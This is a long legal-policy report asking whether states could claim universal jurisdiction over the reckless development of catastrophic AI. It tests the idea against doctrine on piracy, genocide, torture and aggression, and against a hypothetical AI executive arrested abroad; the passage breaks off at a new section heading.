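# Universal jurisdiction and the reckless development of catastrophic AI

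## What universal jurisdiction is and how the argument about AI runs

Universal jurisdiction is a state's authority to try a person for a crime to which it has no link by territory, nationality or special interest. International law allows this for a few grave crimes, including piracy and genocide. The US Federal Judicial Center's *Universal Jurisdiction* reports that more than three quarters of UN members let their courts exercise it over at least one of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture, and counts 36 new prosecutions and 27 convictions in 2024. REDRESS's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) covers 91 cases in 20 countries, though that count also includes prosecutions of crimes abroad that do not rely on universal jurisdiction.

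An argument by analogy would extend universal jurisdiction to the reckless development of catastrophic AI, meaning an AI system with a credible chance of killing a large part of humanity or all of it. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk without intending the harm. No treaty or rule of customary law makes such development an international crime today. Whether the law should do so and whether states would accept such a law are separate questions. It is easy to confuse them with the question of what the law is now, because the argument concludes that "every state may prosecute", which sounds like a description of existing law.

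### Making law, trying people, making arrests

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for several powers. Brandon, in *Jurisdiction and Complementarity*, separates three: the power to make law and decide how far it reaches, the power to put a person through court proceedings, and the power to compel obedience, for instance by arrest or search. O'Keefe (2004), in *Universal Jurisdiction*, argues that in criminal matters the second power is not independent of the first. A criminal court, unlike a civil one, applies only the law of its own state, so it can have no more authority to judge an act abroad than the legislature had to forbid it. That leaves two questions about any prosecution: whether the state had the authority to forbid the act, and whether it had the authority to arrest the suspect where it did.

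A state can follow the rules on enforcement while lacking the authority to make the law it enforces. O'Keefe gives a silly example in which the state of Hernia passes a statute against whistling in the state of Dyspepsia, and its police arrest a Dyspepsian whistler who has come to Hernia on holiday. The arrest breaks no rule about enforcement, since it takes place on Hernian soil, but Hernia had no authority to forbid whistling in another country.

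A state's authority to apply its law to a crime is separate from its authority to seize a suspect abroad. Jalloh (2018), in *A Proposal for the International Law Commission to Study Universal Criminal Jurisdiction*, recounts how Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Nazi murder of the Jews, from Argentina in 1960. Argentina complained of a breach of its sovereignty, and the UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, but Israel's courts still went on to try him.

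Universal jurisdiction is part of a state's power to make law. It expands what the state may prohibit, but does not give its police the right to act in another country.

### The ordinary links, and what remains without them

States do not normally claim to punish whatever they dislike anywhere in the world. They point to a link between themselves and the act, and international practice recognises a handful:

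- Territory: a state may punish what anyone does on its soil.
- Nationality: a state may punish what its own nationals do abroad.
- Nationality of the victim: a state may punish a foreigner who harms its nationals abroad, a claim that states once disputed and now mostly tolerate.
- Protection of vital interests: a state may punish a few acts by foreigners abroad that threaten it directly, such as counterfeiting its currency.

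Some states also claim jurisdiction over acts abroad that have harmful effects on their territory. O'Keefe calls this basis controversial, though not objectionable in every case.

A state that prosecutes with none of these links is relying on universal jurisdiction. *The Princeton Principles on Universal Jurisdiction* (Princeton University Program in Law and Public Affairs, 2001) defines this in the usual wording as criminal jurisdiction "based solely on the nature of the crime". The Principles are proposals by scholars and practitioners and have no legal force of their own. Jalloh uses much the same definition but grants that no single definition is accepted everywhere.

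O'Keefe adds that the link must exist when the person acts. If a state could create the link afterwards, it would be punishing someone for conduct its law did not forbid them to engage in at the time, and the world's main legal traditions reject retroactive punishment. So if a suspect commits an act abroad and later travels to another country, their arrival puts them within reach of that country's police but does not give the country a territorial link to the act.

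Authorities disagree about whether a state may exercise universal jurisdiction over a suspect who is outside its territory. The Princeton principles require the suspect to be present before the court. Several judges of the International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2002, in a case about a Belgian arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. O'Keefe thinks the judges confused what a law covers with how it is enforced. In his view, if a state may forbid the act, international law does not stop it from issuing a warrant for someone who is elsewhere. The disagreement does not matter if the suspect is already in the state's territory.

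### Custom and treaty

A state needs a source of authority to exercise its power abroad. The classic statement of this rule comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without "a permissive rule derived from international custom or from a convention". Customary international law consists of rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. A convention, or treaty, binds the states that join it.

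The *Lotus* judgment also says, as Brandon explains, that states have wide discretion to extend their own laws to acts abroad unless a rule prohibits it. Read generously, this would let any state criminalise dangerous AI development anywhere, because no rule forbids this. O'Keefe doubts that the passage matters much, because in practice states tolerate one another's claims of jurisdiction only when they rest on a recognised ground, whatever the starting presumption. The presumption affects little beyond who bears the burden of proof. A prosecutor who relied on *Lotus* alone would therefore risk objections from other governments.

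The recognised grounds for jurisdiction change, sometimes quickly. Brandon notes that as late as 1979 US federal courts refused to accept the victim's nationality as a ground for punishing a murder abroad. In 1986 Congress passed a law that accepted that ground for terrorist killings of Americans.

Many treaties oblige each member to prosecute or extradite a suspect found on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the offence took place. O'Keefe counts this as universal jurisdiction because the prosecuting state needs no link to the crime. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, whom O'Keefe quotes, did not call it universal jurisdiction because only treaty members have the power. Cassese also doubted that members could use it against nationals of a state that had not joined the treaty, unless customary international law already prohibited the crime or the crime affected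 a member's territory or people. O'Keefe accepts the substance of Cassese's view but still calls the power universal jurisdiction.

Universal jurisdiction is the authority of a single state acting through its own courts, which makes it different from the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. The court is a permanent body in The Hague that tries individuals for the core international crimes of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its power comes from the treaty that created it, and it can normally act only if the crime was committed on a member's territory or by a member's national, unless the Security Council refers a situation to it. Popular accounts often confuse the two kinds of jurisdiction. For example, the Federal Judicial Center writes that the Allied powers asserted universal jurisdiction at Nuremberg, but according to an African Union document,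 the tribunal's charter did not provide for universal jurisdiction and the proceedings did not rely on it.

Governments have not settled what the principle covers. The Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee, has debated it every year since 2009, when African states put it on the agenda out of concern that European courts were using it selectively. Jalloh describes disagreement over the definition, the list of crimes and the conditions for using the power. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN's expert body for developing international law, recommended the subject for its long-term programme. The committee took it up again in October 2026, when the International Committee of the Red Cross delivered its *Statement on universal jurisdiction to the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee* (2026). That session, the committee's working group considered how the principle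 differs from "other related concepts", according to the United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction*. Anyone who proposes adding a new crime is therefore extending a principle with a settled core and disputed limits.

### A chief executive lands in State B

This report uses one hypothetical case throughout. A company in State A trains an AI system that its own staff believe has a 5% chance of killing most people. State A does not ban such work. The company's chief executive, who knows of the estimate, then flies to State B, which has no link to the project. The project has no staff, data centre, investors or customers there. State B's parliament has already made the reckless development of catastrophic AI a crime wherever it happens, and police are waiting at the airport to arrest the executive.

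Both the 5% risk and the legal gap in State A are plausible. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Pearce 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance that unaligned AI ends humanity within a century at one in ten. His estimate covers all AI systems over that period, so a 5% risk from a single system is a good deal worse. On the legal gap, a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, urges Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence there and criticises the fact that the country's AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis.

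Universal jurisdiction can apply to business executives. The Federal Judicial Center's list of universal jurisdiction cases includes a Swedish prosecution of oil company executives for aiding atrocities in what is now South Sudan. But those executives were charged with a kind of crime that international law already recognised.

The arrest is legally easy because it happens on State B's own soil. It is harder for State B to show that it could forbid this conduct in State A, which is the same problem Hernia had with whistling. The date of the statute also matters, because if parliament passed it after the training, the chief executive could object to retroactive punishment. O'Keefe points out that a late national statute is no injustice for crimes under international law, because international law already forbade the act when the person committed it. But a developer of dangerous AI has broken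 no such prior rule.

A sceptic might say that State B does have a large link to the case, because its people are among those the system could kill. If the system had a 5% chance of killing at least half of State B's ten million inhabitants, the expected deaths there would be at least 250,000. On this view, State B could rely on the nationality of the victims or the protection of vital interests instead of universal jurisdiction. Courts have moved some way in this direction. Brandon cites a ruling by the Privy Council, a British court of final appeal for overseas territories, that English courts may try unfinished crimes committed abroad if the plotters intended them to result in offences in England. O'Keefe reports that states have raised little objection to prosecutions of foreign conspiracies to commit murder or import drugs.

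These precedents concern people who aim at a result in a particular country. The chief executive does not intend to kill anyone, in State B or elsewhere, and hopes for the 95% chance that no catastrophe occurs. State B would have to extend the ordinary jurisdictional links from intended harm to risked harm, and from a few specific offences to a new one. This may still be worth attempting, because if it worked for State B it would work for every other country too, and the practical result would be much like universal jurisdiction, on a different legal basis. On O'Keefe's definition, though, a prosecution based on a threat to the state's own fundamental interests is not universal jurisdiction. The argument by analogy therefore has to assume that State B claims no special danger to itself.

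### The premises

Stated barely, the argument runs:

1. Some crimes are open to prosecution by every state because they share a certain feature.
2. The reckless development of catastrophic AI has that feature.
3. Therefore every state may prosecute the reckless development of catastrophic AI.

If this argument is sound, State B may try the chief executive. The argument depends mostly on the word "because" in the first premise, which means that the feature must be enough by itself to give every state jurisdiction over a crime. Showing that piracy, genocide and the other crimes all have the feature does not establish this, since many acts that only the local state may punish might have it too. A brutal murder, for example, is grave and condemned by every legal system, yet a foreign state with no link to it has no general right to try the murderer.

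The feature may explain why states agreed to let one another prosecute these crimes, while the agreement itself confers the authority to do so. If so, the analogy gives governments a reason to add reckless AI development to the list, but it doesn't permit State B to act before they do. The argument would then support only a proposal for new law.

The feature could be that the conduct is beyond any state's control. Pirates operated on the high seas, where no government ruled, and Jalloh gives the wish to punish people outside every state's jurisdiction as one rationale for universal jurisdiction. The company in State A does not obviously fit, because it occupies buildings in a country with police and courts, and State A could close it. A defender of the analogy would have to argue that something else is beyond control, perhaps the finished system, which governments might be unable to contain.

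Another candidate is a wrong against humanity, one so grave that it concerns everyone, not only the people in the place where it happens. Jalloh draws on earlier work by the International Law Commission, which observed that the state where such crimes occur may have "passively tolerated or encouraged" them. That description fits State A fairly well. But genocide and crimes against humanity have victims by the time a case reaches court, whereas the chief executive's project, by the staff's own estimate, has a 95% chance of killing nobody. The charge would therefore have to be an endangerment offence, a crime that consists in creating a danger whether or not harm follows. The second premise then needs the further claim that exposing humanity to the risk of destruction wrongs humanity even when the danger passes.

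The remaining candidate is agreement by treaty. States have used treaties to let one another prosecute aircraft hijacking and torture, and they could do the same for AI. Unlike the other features, this one depends on what governments have signed rather than on the conduct itself. On this account, the second premise is plainly false at present, but governments could make it true. A treaty would also apply only among the states that joined, so if State A stayed out, the chief executive might still have a good defence.

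Current proposals assume that no such law exists. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* argues for expanding international criminal law to cover omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, which it treats as distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. Even that expansion would not cover a chief executive who intends no harm. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on international red lines for it (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

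Pearce comes closer to discussing criminal law, but considers the International Criminal Court as a model for enforcing an AI treaty and does not address universal jurisdiction. Pearce concedes that the court's existing crimes may reasonably seem far more heinous than a developer pushing the limits of what is allowed, and thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. The concession about heinousness counts against the second premise when the shared feature is meant to be a wrong against humanity. The prediction about states applies less directly to universal jurisdiction, because State B could use its existing courts. It would still need other states to accept that the chief executive had committed a crime that State B had the right to punish.

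## Crimes that any state may try under customary law

State B's best hope is a customary rule, because it would bind State A even if State A has signed no treaty. State B would have to prove both a general practice among states and the legal conviction behind it (*opinio juris*). Few crimes pass this test. Piracy does, and most lawyers would add genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. They disagree about which other crimes qualify, and even about what evidence would settle the question.

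### What *Lotus* decided

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 is the usual starting point, though it did not concern universal jurisdiction. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, and Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless France found a rule against it. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

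The court's general remarks favour Turkey's approach, but Turkey also had an ordinary link to the case. The collision had its effects aboard a Turkish ship, which the court treated much like Turkish territory. State B has no such link. Governments also disliked the result. A 1958 treaty reserved criminal cases over collisions at sea to the ship's flag state and the accused officer's own state, and the present UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats the rule. State B should therefore expect other governments to ask which recognised crime it is prosecuting.

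### From piracy to crimes against humanity

Piracy is the most firmly established of these crimes, largely because it happens at sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try the people aboard, and hardly anyone disputes that customary law allows the same.

Slave trading is usually listed next to piracy, but much less evidence supports its inclusion. Britain suppressed the nineteenth-century trade largely through treaties in which other states let British warships search their vessels, and it would hardly have needed those treaties if any state could already act. The modern convention lets a warship board a suspected slave ship but does not provide for trying the crew, as it does for pirates. Much of the recent evidence consists of statements. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2024), Canada,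 speaking also for Australia and New Zealand in an October 2023 debate, named slavery among the crimes well established in customary law, along with piracy, genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture.

*What Is an International Crime?* (Heller 2017) collects counts of how many states punish each of the core international crimes in their own law. Many of the counts come from a 2012 Amnesty International survey. They are a rough guide to how many states claim universal jurisdiction, since a state may punish genocide committed at home without claiming the power to punish it wherever it occurs.

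| Crime | States that punish it in their own law | Treaty that requires them to |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes in wars between states | about 140 | Geneva Conventions, for the gravest breaches; every state has joined |
| Genocide | about 118 | Genocide Convention, with 147 members at the time |
| War crimes in civil wars | nearly 100 | none |
| Crimes against humanity | about 90 | none, apart from one on apartheid |
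| Aggression | about 37 | none |

The case for universal jurisdiction is strongest for war crimes, at least in wars between states. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige every state to search for people suspected of the gravest breaches and to try them or hand them over, whatever their nationality. Every state has joined the conventions, so a prosecutor hardly needs to rely on customary law. No treaty imposes the same duty in civil wars, where the case for universal jurisdiction depends on national laws and UN resolutions.

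Crimes against humanity have no general treaty. After five years of stagnation, the UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to open formal negotiations on one, and its legal committee was discussing the preparations in October 2026 (Wetzel, *In Ergänzung zu Rom*, 2026). Yet prosecutors use this crime more than any other. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* counts 157 charges of crimes against humanity in the cases it followed during 2025, compared with 88 of genocide and 82 of war crimes. Some of those cases rely on the nationality of the suspect or the victim. Even so, the figures show that a crime can become firmly established in the courts before governments write a treaty about it, which makes crimes against humanity the most encouraging precedent on the list for anyone who wants to add another crime.

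### Genocide and the Eichmann trial

Any general right to try genocide must come from custom, because the Genocide Convention does not grant one. Article VI provides only for trial by the state where the killing took place or by an international court whose authority the states concerned have accepted. The drafters considered universal jurisdiction in 1948 and rejected it. The leading precedent for a customary right is Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961.

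Israel tried Eichmann under a 1950 statute for crimes committed in Europe before the state of Israel existed, so it had no link to them by territory or nationality at the time. The Jerusalem court, as Heller quotes it, relied on "the universal character of the crimes in question". It reasoned that the crimes were offences against the law of nations itself and that, with no international court to try them, international law depended on the courts of every country. As a separate ground, the judges cited the tie between Israel and the Jewish people, whom Eichmann had set out to destroy. They read Article VI as a minimum obligation between treaty members that left older customary powers intact. Israel's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1962.

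Eichmann's lawyer also objected to the kidnapping. The judges answered that it had wronged Argentina and that only Argentina could complain of it. Argentina and Israel had already declared the incident closed in August 1960, after a Security Council resolution that June asked Israel to make reparation and mentioned the worldwide concern that Eichmann should face justice. Other governments largely did not challenge Israel's claim to try him, which did much to make the trial a precedent.

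State B could borrow only part of the reasoning, because the chief executive, unlike Eichmann, has broken no earlier rule and killed nobody.

### Torture, aggression and terrorism

The claim that any state may try torture under customary law is respectable, but it relies on a treaty, the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, which obliges members to prosecute or extradite suspects they find. When Britain's highest court considered the extradition of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1999, one judge wrote that crimes against humanity "are triable anywhere", but the majority allowed extradition only for torture committed after Britain had made torture abroad an offence under its own law. Recent practice strengthens the claim. In 2025 a US court convicted Michael Sang Correa, a Gambian, of torture in The Gambia and sentenced him to 67 and a half years. Smith, in *Coming to a Courtroom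 Near You*, describes him as the first foreigner convicted under the US torture statute whose only tie to the country was his presence there. Heller notes that only a small minority of scholars yet count torture as a true international crime.

Aggression, the waging of an unlawful war, is more instructive for AI because it suggests that a crime's gravity alone does not give every state the right to try it. The Nuremberg judges called aggression the supreme international crime, and few acts put more people in danger. Yet only about 37 states punish it, and Heller thinks it "extremely unlikely" that states have a general duty to do so. Even Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are deeply concerned about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, told the UN committee in 2023 that they expected the International Criminal Court or a special tribunal to deal with aggression. In discussing universal jurisdiction,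 they named genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not aggression.

In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), a US appeals court held that customary law did not provide universal jurisdiction over terrorism. Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, also planted a bomb on a Philippine Airlines flight to Tokyo in 1994, killing a Japanese passenger. The trial judge upheld the charge over the airline bombing on the basis of universal jurisdiction. The appeals court rejected this basis because governments had never agreed on what terrorism was. It accepted universal jurisdiction over piracy, war crimes and crimes against humanity, which it said had fairly precise definitions and universal condemnation. It also faulted the trial judge for relying on scholars, whose writings can be evidence of custom but cannot create it.

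The court still upheld jurisdiction over Yousef. A 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage obliged the United States to prosecute or extradite him. Because the bombing had been a rehearsal for attacks on American airliners, the court could also rely on the principle that a state may try crimes that threaten its own interests.

The court's objection that terrorism has no agreed definition would also apply with some force to reckless AI development. Most governments roughly agree on what piracy is, but they have not agreed how likely a catastrophe must be before training a system counts as reckless, or whose estimate a court should believe. Some governments still treat terrorism as subject to universal jurisdiction, and in the United Nations debate one delegation has listed it among the most serious international crimes. *Yousef* does not bind courts in other countries, but the court used the orthodox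 method, recognizing universal jurisdiction only as far as states agreed on it.

### The *Arrest Warrant* case

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had a chance in 2002 to decide which crimes any state may try, but declined to do so. A Belgian investigating judge had issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then the Congolese foreign minister, over speeches in 1998 that had allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. He was not in Belgium, but Belgium claimed universal jurisdiction. Congo at first disputed that claim, but later argued only that a serving foreign minister has immunity. The court agreed with Congo by thirteen votes to three and ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. It did not rule on whether Belgium could have prosecuted somebody without immunity.

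Several judges disagreed, in separate opinions, on the question the court had skipped. The court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, thought that custom recognised true universal jurisdiction only over piracy, and that the treaties on crimes such as hijacking and torture reached only suspects already on a state's territory. In a joint opinion, Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal found no established practice of prosecuting absent foreigners for crimes without a link to the prosecuting state, but no rule against it either. They would have allowed it for the most heinous crimes under certain conditions, including that the suspect's own state first have the chance to act. They also called the broad language of *Lotus* the high-water mark of a laissez-faire era. Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed for the case, relied on that language to argue that Belgium needed no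 permission.

These opinions are not binding, but they show how short a careful lawyer could still make the list in 2002. State B would have a weak case under Guillaume's opinion. The three judges who wrote jointly might be open to its case, since the chief executive is at State B's airport and holds no public office, but they would want proof that states regard reckless AI development as heinous, as they do massacre.

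### Heller's question

If enough states wanted an AI crime, the steps they would have to take to create one would depend on how an act becomes an international crime. Heller disagrees with almost everyone in his field about how that happens.

The standard view is that international law criminalises some acts directly, so a person who commits genocide would be committing a crime even if every state allowed it. Heller calls this the direct criminalisation thesis and thinks the evidence for it is poor. International tribunals insist that their law comes from what states do and say. But when states write treaties about these crimes, they nearly always promise to punish them under their own laws. Heller finds only one multilateral treaty, on time limits for prosecution, that affirms direct criminalisation. His alternative, the national criminalisation thesis, holds that an act is an international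 crime when international law obliges every state to make it a crime and prosecute it. He points out that 59 states allow universal jurisdiction only when the state where the crime happened fails to prosecute, a condition that makes sense if that state had a duty to prosecute.

If the standard view is right, an AI crime could apply to the chief executive despite State A's permissive law. States would first have to declare, through a treaty that nearly all of them joined or through consistent practice, that no individual anywhere may recklessly develop catastrophic AI. They have the power to do this, but by Heller's account they have not clearly done it even for genocide.

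On Heller's own view, these rules would have to bind State A. He writes that conduct is not universally criminal "if even one state is free to permit" it. A treaty could make it so only if every state joined. Customary law could do so only through a peremptory rule, one so fundamental that no state can escape it by objecting. Such a rule needs the acceptance of a "very large majority" of states, and nobody has said how large. Heller admits that this test is vague enough to let in the moral reasoning he wanted to keep out.

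He gives an example that fits AI fairly well. Suppose the United States, Canada and Mexico agree by treaty that killing a brown bear is an international crime, and set up a joint court. The court may try a Russian who kills a bear in Canada but not one who kills a bear in Russia, because the three states can pool only the powers they already have, and none of them has jurisdiction over what a Russian does in Russia. Adding members does not help much, since a court founded by 190 of the world's 196 states still could not try nationals of the other six for killing bears in their own countries. A coalition of worried governments that passed identical AI statutes would be in the same position with regard to State A, unless customary law had changed.

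Piracy is a problem for Heller's account, however. As he notes, the law of the sea convention does not specifically require states to make piracy a crime, although they may all try pirates. State B could argue that, as with piracy, it needs only a shared permission, and that State A's duties are irrelevant. This seems right about State B's own authority, but State B would still have to show that states share such a permission.

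### How often states use the power

Langer and Eason (2019), in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction*, tried to find every universal jurisdiction complaint over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or torture from 1961 to 2017. They count by suspect and leave out piracy and slave trading. They found nearly 2,000 complaints or official investigations and 61 completed trials, about one for every 32 complaints or investigations. The complaint count is a rough measure, because it includes an estimated 300 suspects from one German investigation into Syria and because anyone can file a complaint. Trials are public and expensive, so they are better evidence of what governments will support. Completed trials rose from 8 in the decade to 1997 to 18 in the next decade and 34 in the decade to 2017.

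These numbers show that the use of universal jurisdiction rose even though scholars had been declaring its end since Belgium narrowed its law in 2003 and Spain did the same in 2009. The rise has continued. TRIAL International counts 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025, in proceedings that involved at least 338 suspects. A Finnish court sentenced a Russian to life in prison in the first universal jurisdiction conviction for crimes in the war in Ukraine. Kosovo, Peru, Poland and Türkiye took their first steps in prosecuting international crimes committed abroad.

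The scholar Garrod rejects the count. Langer and Eason report that he examined 34 trials and argued that every one relied on a treaty duty to extradite or prosecute, so none was true universal jurisdiction. They reply with the case of Adolfo Scilingo, an Argentine officer whom Spain convicted of killing 30 people. There was no evidence that any of the victims was Spanish, and Spain's highest court relied on customary law. This is a good reply to so sweeping a claim. But even if Garrod is only partly right, State B has reason to worry, because the more of these trials depend on treaties, the less evidence they provide of customary law.

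Most defendants tried under universal jurisdiction have been low-ranking people who already lived in the prosecuting country. Langer and Eason call them "low-cost" because their home states were too weak or too uninterested to retaliate. Langer's *Universal Jurisdiction Is Not Disappearing* (2015) distinguishes two purposes for the power. A state may act as a "global enforcer" that punishes core crimes wherever they happen, or it may only want to offer "no safe haven" to people who have committed them. The trials mostly fit the second purpose. An AI executive from a rich and powerful State A who makes a short visit to State B would not be seeking refuge there, and would be among the defendants whose prosecution carries the greatest risk of retaliation. TRIAL International counts 35 businesspeople or companies among the suspects of 2025, but adds that universal jurisdiction cases have rarely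 held economic actors, or powerful people in general, to account.

### Seventeen years in the Sixth Committee

The African Group, which brought universal jurisdiction before the Sixth Committee in 2009, objects when individual judges outside Africa indict serving African presidents and ministers, but not when states prosecute collectively. The United Nations reported that in the 2024 debate the group complained again that non-African states were using the principle on Africans without the consent of African states.

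The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, says that states must avoid "any unwarranted expansion of the list of crimes". The Nordic countries, by contrast, warn against any exhaustive list because it could let serious offenders escape. According to the United Nations, one delegate said in 2021 that states still lacked a consensus and would do better to settle such questions through treaties, and Russia agreed.

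The committee's working group has made little progress. According to the United Nations record, its chair reported in November 2024 that the text under discussion had not changed since 2016. Some delegations doubted that there was any consensus on the principle. One view was that states should judge each candidate crime by the purpose of universal jurisdiction, together with "a robust analysis of State practice and opinio juris". Reckless AI development would have to meet the same test.

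Governments also disagree about whether to ask for expert help. Latin American and Caribbean states welcomed the International Law Commission's decision to list the topic, while the Non-Aligned Movement called a study premature. The General Assembly's 2024 draft resolution only notes the decision. In 2026, after seventeen years, the committee was still working on the definition, and the working group asked how the principle differs from related concepts. The Latin American and Caribbean states had already distinguished it in 2023 from the duty to extradite or prosecute and from the jurisdiction of international courts.

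The worry about selective use has some basis. Smith, using Langer and Eason's data, reports that 45.9% of those tried between 1961 and 2017 were African, and 52.9% in the last decade of that period. Langer and Eason interpret the data more favourably, noting that the great majority of complaints concerned people from outside Africa, and that most of the Africans tried had become citizens or residents of the prosecuting country before the case began. That explains the pattern but doesn't fully answer the worry, because mainly European courts still choose whom to try. An older objection concerns sovereignty, and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned in 2001 of a tyranny of judges.

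Supporters of a longer list answer that without it, people who commit terrible acts under a friendly or helpless government will go free. They can add, as Langer and Eason do, that Kissinger's fears have not come true, since decades of trials have done little visible damage to relations between states. But Langer and Eason also show that the trials caused little friction because few governments cared to defend the accused, so the point may not carry over to AI. The first AI defendants would probably come from the richest countries. African governments could hardly call that neo-colonial, but the governments with most to lose would be the ones best able to resist.

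### Reckless AI development under the test

No state is known to have passed a law like State B's, and none has tried anyone for such an offence. Aggression is covered by about 37 national laws, and even that is too little state practice to let any state try it under customary law.

Custom can form quickly if states act together, but the International Court of Justice held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 that the practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For AI, these are most obviously the few countries that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China. State B could reply that every country whose people might die is specially affected. That is a fair reading of the phrase and would give small states more weight, but American or Chinese opposition would still count against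 the rule.

Evidence of legal conviction is no better, and some apparent support suggests the opposite. When the UN human rights chief calls on countries to agree on red lines for AI, he implies that they have not yet done so, and he does not speak for a state. A government that campaigns for a new treaty against dangerous AI suggests that existing law permits such AI. A government would provide evidence of legal conviction if it passed a statute like State B's and declared that international law already entitled it to do so.

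State B could be that government. Its statute would be the first piece of state practice, and the arrest at the airport would be the second. Whether a new rule formed would then depend on how other states reacted. Silence can amount to acceptance, as it largely did in the Eichmann case, but Heller notes that this is true only when the circumstances called for a response. State A would certainly protest, and that would count against the new rule. Silence from countries with no AI industry would be weak evidence of acceptance, because the rule would place no burden on them.

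## The comparison with piracy

State B has no customary rule about AI to rely on, but it can argue from the rule on piracy, the oldest on the list. For centuries piracy was the only crime that every state could try, and after 1945 lawyers cited it as a precedent for adding genocide and torture. Whether it is a useful precedent for AI depends on why states made an exception for pirates, which is surprisingly hard to determine.

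### What counts as piracy

Article 101 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines the crime, and the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* reproduces its text. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused:

- committed an illegal act of violence or detention, or an act of "depredation", meaning plunder;
- did so for private ends;
- belonged to the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft; and
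- directed the act against another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or the people or property aboard it, or else against a target in a place outside every state's jurisdiction.

The article also covers people who willingly help run a ship when they know the facts that make it a pirate ship, and people who incite piracy or intentionally facilitate it.

The legal definition of piracy is narrower than the everyday one. Passengers who hijack the ship they are travelling on are not pirates, because on the high seas the definition requires a second ship. Robbers who board a tanker within 12 nautical miles of the coast are not pirates either, and normally only the coastal state may police them. However, the requirement that pirates act for "private ends" can be read broadly. In 2013 a US appeals court held that activists who attacked Japanese whaling ships had acted for private ends, even though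 they wanted to protect whales rather than make money. On that reading, an AI developer who claimed to be working for the good of humanity would still have private ends.

Article 105 lets a state seize pirate ships and try the people aboard. The seizure must take place on the high seas or in "any other place outside the jurisdiction of any State". The International Law Commission drafted these words in the 1950s, and Roach (2010) explains in *Countering Piracy off Somalia* that it was thinking mainly of islands that no country owned. One member mentioned Pacific islets where people collected guano. Few such places remain, and one textbook suggests that the phrase now covers only the waters around Antarctica, if anything.

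Some lawyers read Article 105 as letting only the state that seized the pirates try them. Roach, a former US State Department lawyer, disagrees. The convention also requires states to cooperate against piracy as fully as possible, and navies off Somalia handed dozens of suspects to Kenya for trial. State B can draw on this rule only if Roach is right, because it would arrest the chief executive at an airport rather than at sea.

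Interpretation alone could not extend the definition to AI. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, considered whether to recommend a wider definition for violence at sea, and noted that even this would require amending the convention. State B has to argue instead that the reason for the piracy rule also applies to AI.

### Why every state may try pirates

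One explanation for universal jurisdiction over piracy is that no state controls the high seas, so pirates have no local police to fear and the law lets any navy step in. Eugene Kontorovich's *The Piracy Analogy* (2004) raises two objections. First, the ships that pirates attack fly some country's flag, so at least one state could always try the pirates under the ordinary rules. Second, if every country is waiting for another to pay for policing the seas, extending jurisdiction to countries with even less at stake would do little to help. These objections may be slightly too strong, since universal jurisdiction lets a nearby warship act without first working out which state would ordinarily have jurisdiction over the pirates.

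Pirates also act without any government's authority. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Piracy and International Law* points out that their home country is therefore unlikely to protest when another state tries them. Kontorovich accepts that this makes a dispute less likely, but the victims' governments could still object. Britain might well have done so if France had tried pirates who robbed only British ships.

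Another explanation is that piracy threatens everyone's trade. A ship may have owners in one country, the flag of another, a crew from a third and cargo bound for several more. An attack on it affects all those countries, and the Jerusalem Center notes that it also raises insurance costs and prices for everyone else.

Kontorovich argues that the old phrase *hostis humani generis*, "enemy of mankind", only restates the conclusion that anyone may punish a pirate, though lawyers still quote it as an explanation. *Hostis* meant an enemy in war, and writers first used the phrase for sea raiders organised enough to fight all their neighbours. A New York court discussed it in 1885 in the case of the *Ambrose Light*, a Colombian rebel ship. Its owners said that they could not be enemies of all mankind because they were fighting only one government. The judge doubted that any pirates had ever robbed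 all nations alike, and called the phrase a "mere embellishment". His remark is hard to dispute, but it is not binding because he decided the case on another ground.

Kontorovich himself gives a more mundane explanation in *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction* (2004). Pirates disguised their ships and lied about where they came from, so a court could be fairly sure that it had an ordinary link to the crime but unable to prove it. He describes universal jurisdiction as a presumption that spared courts from having to prove the link. He also allows that the rule may have been partly a historical accident that survived because states so rarely used it.

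### Pirates with a licence

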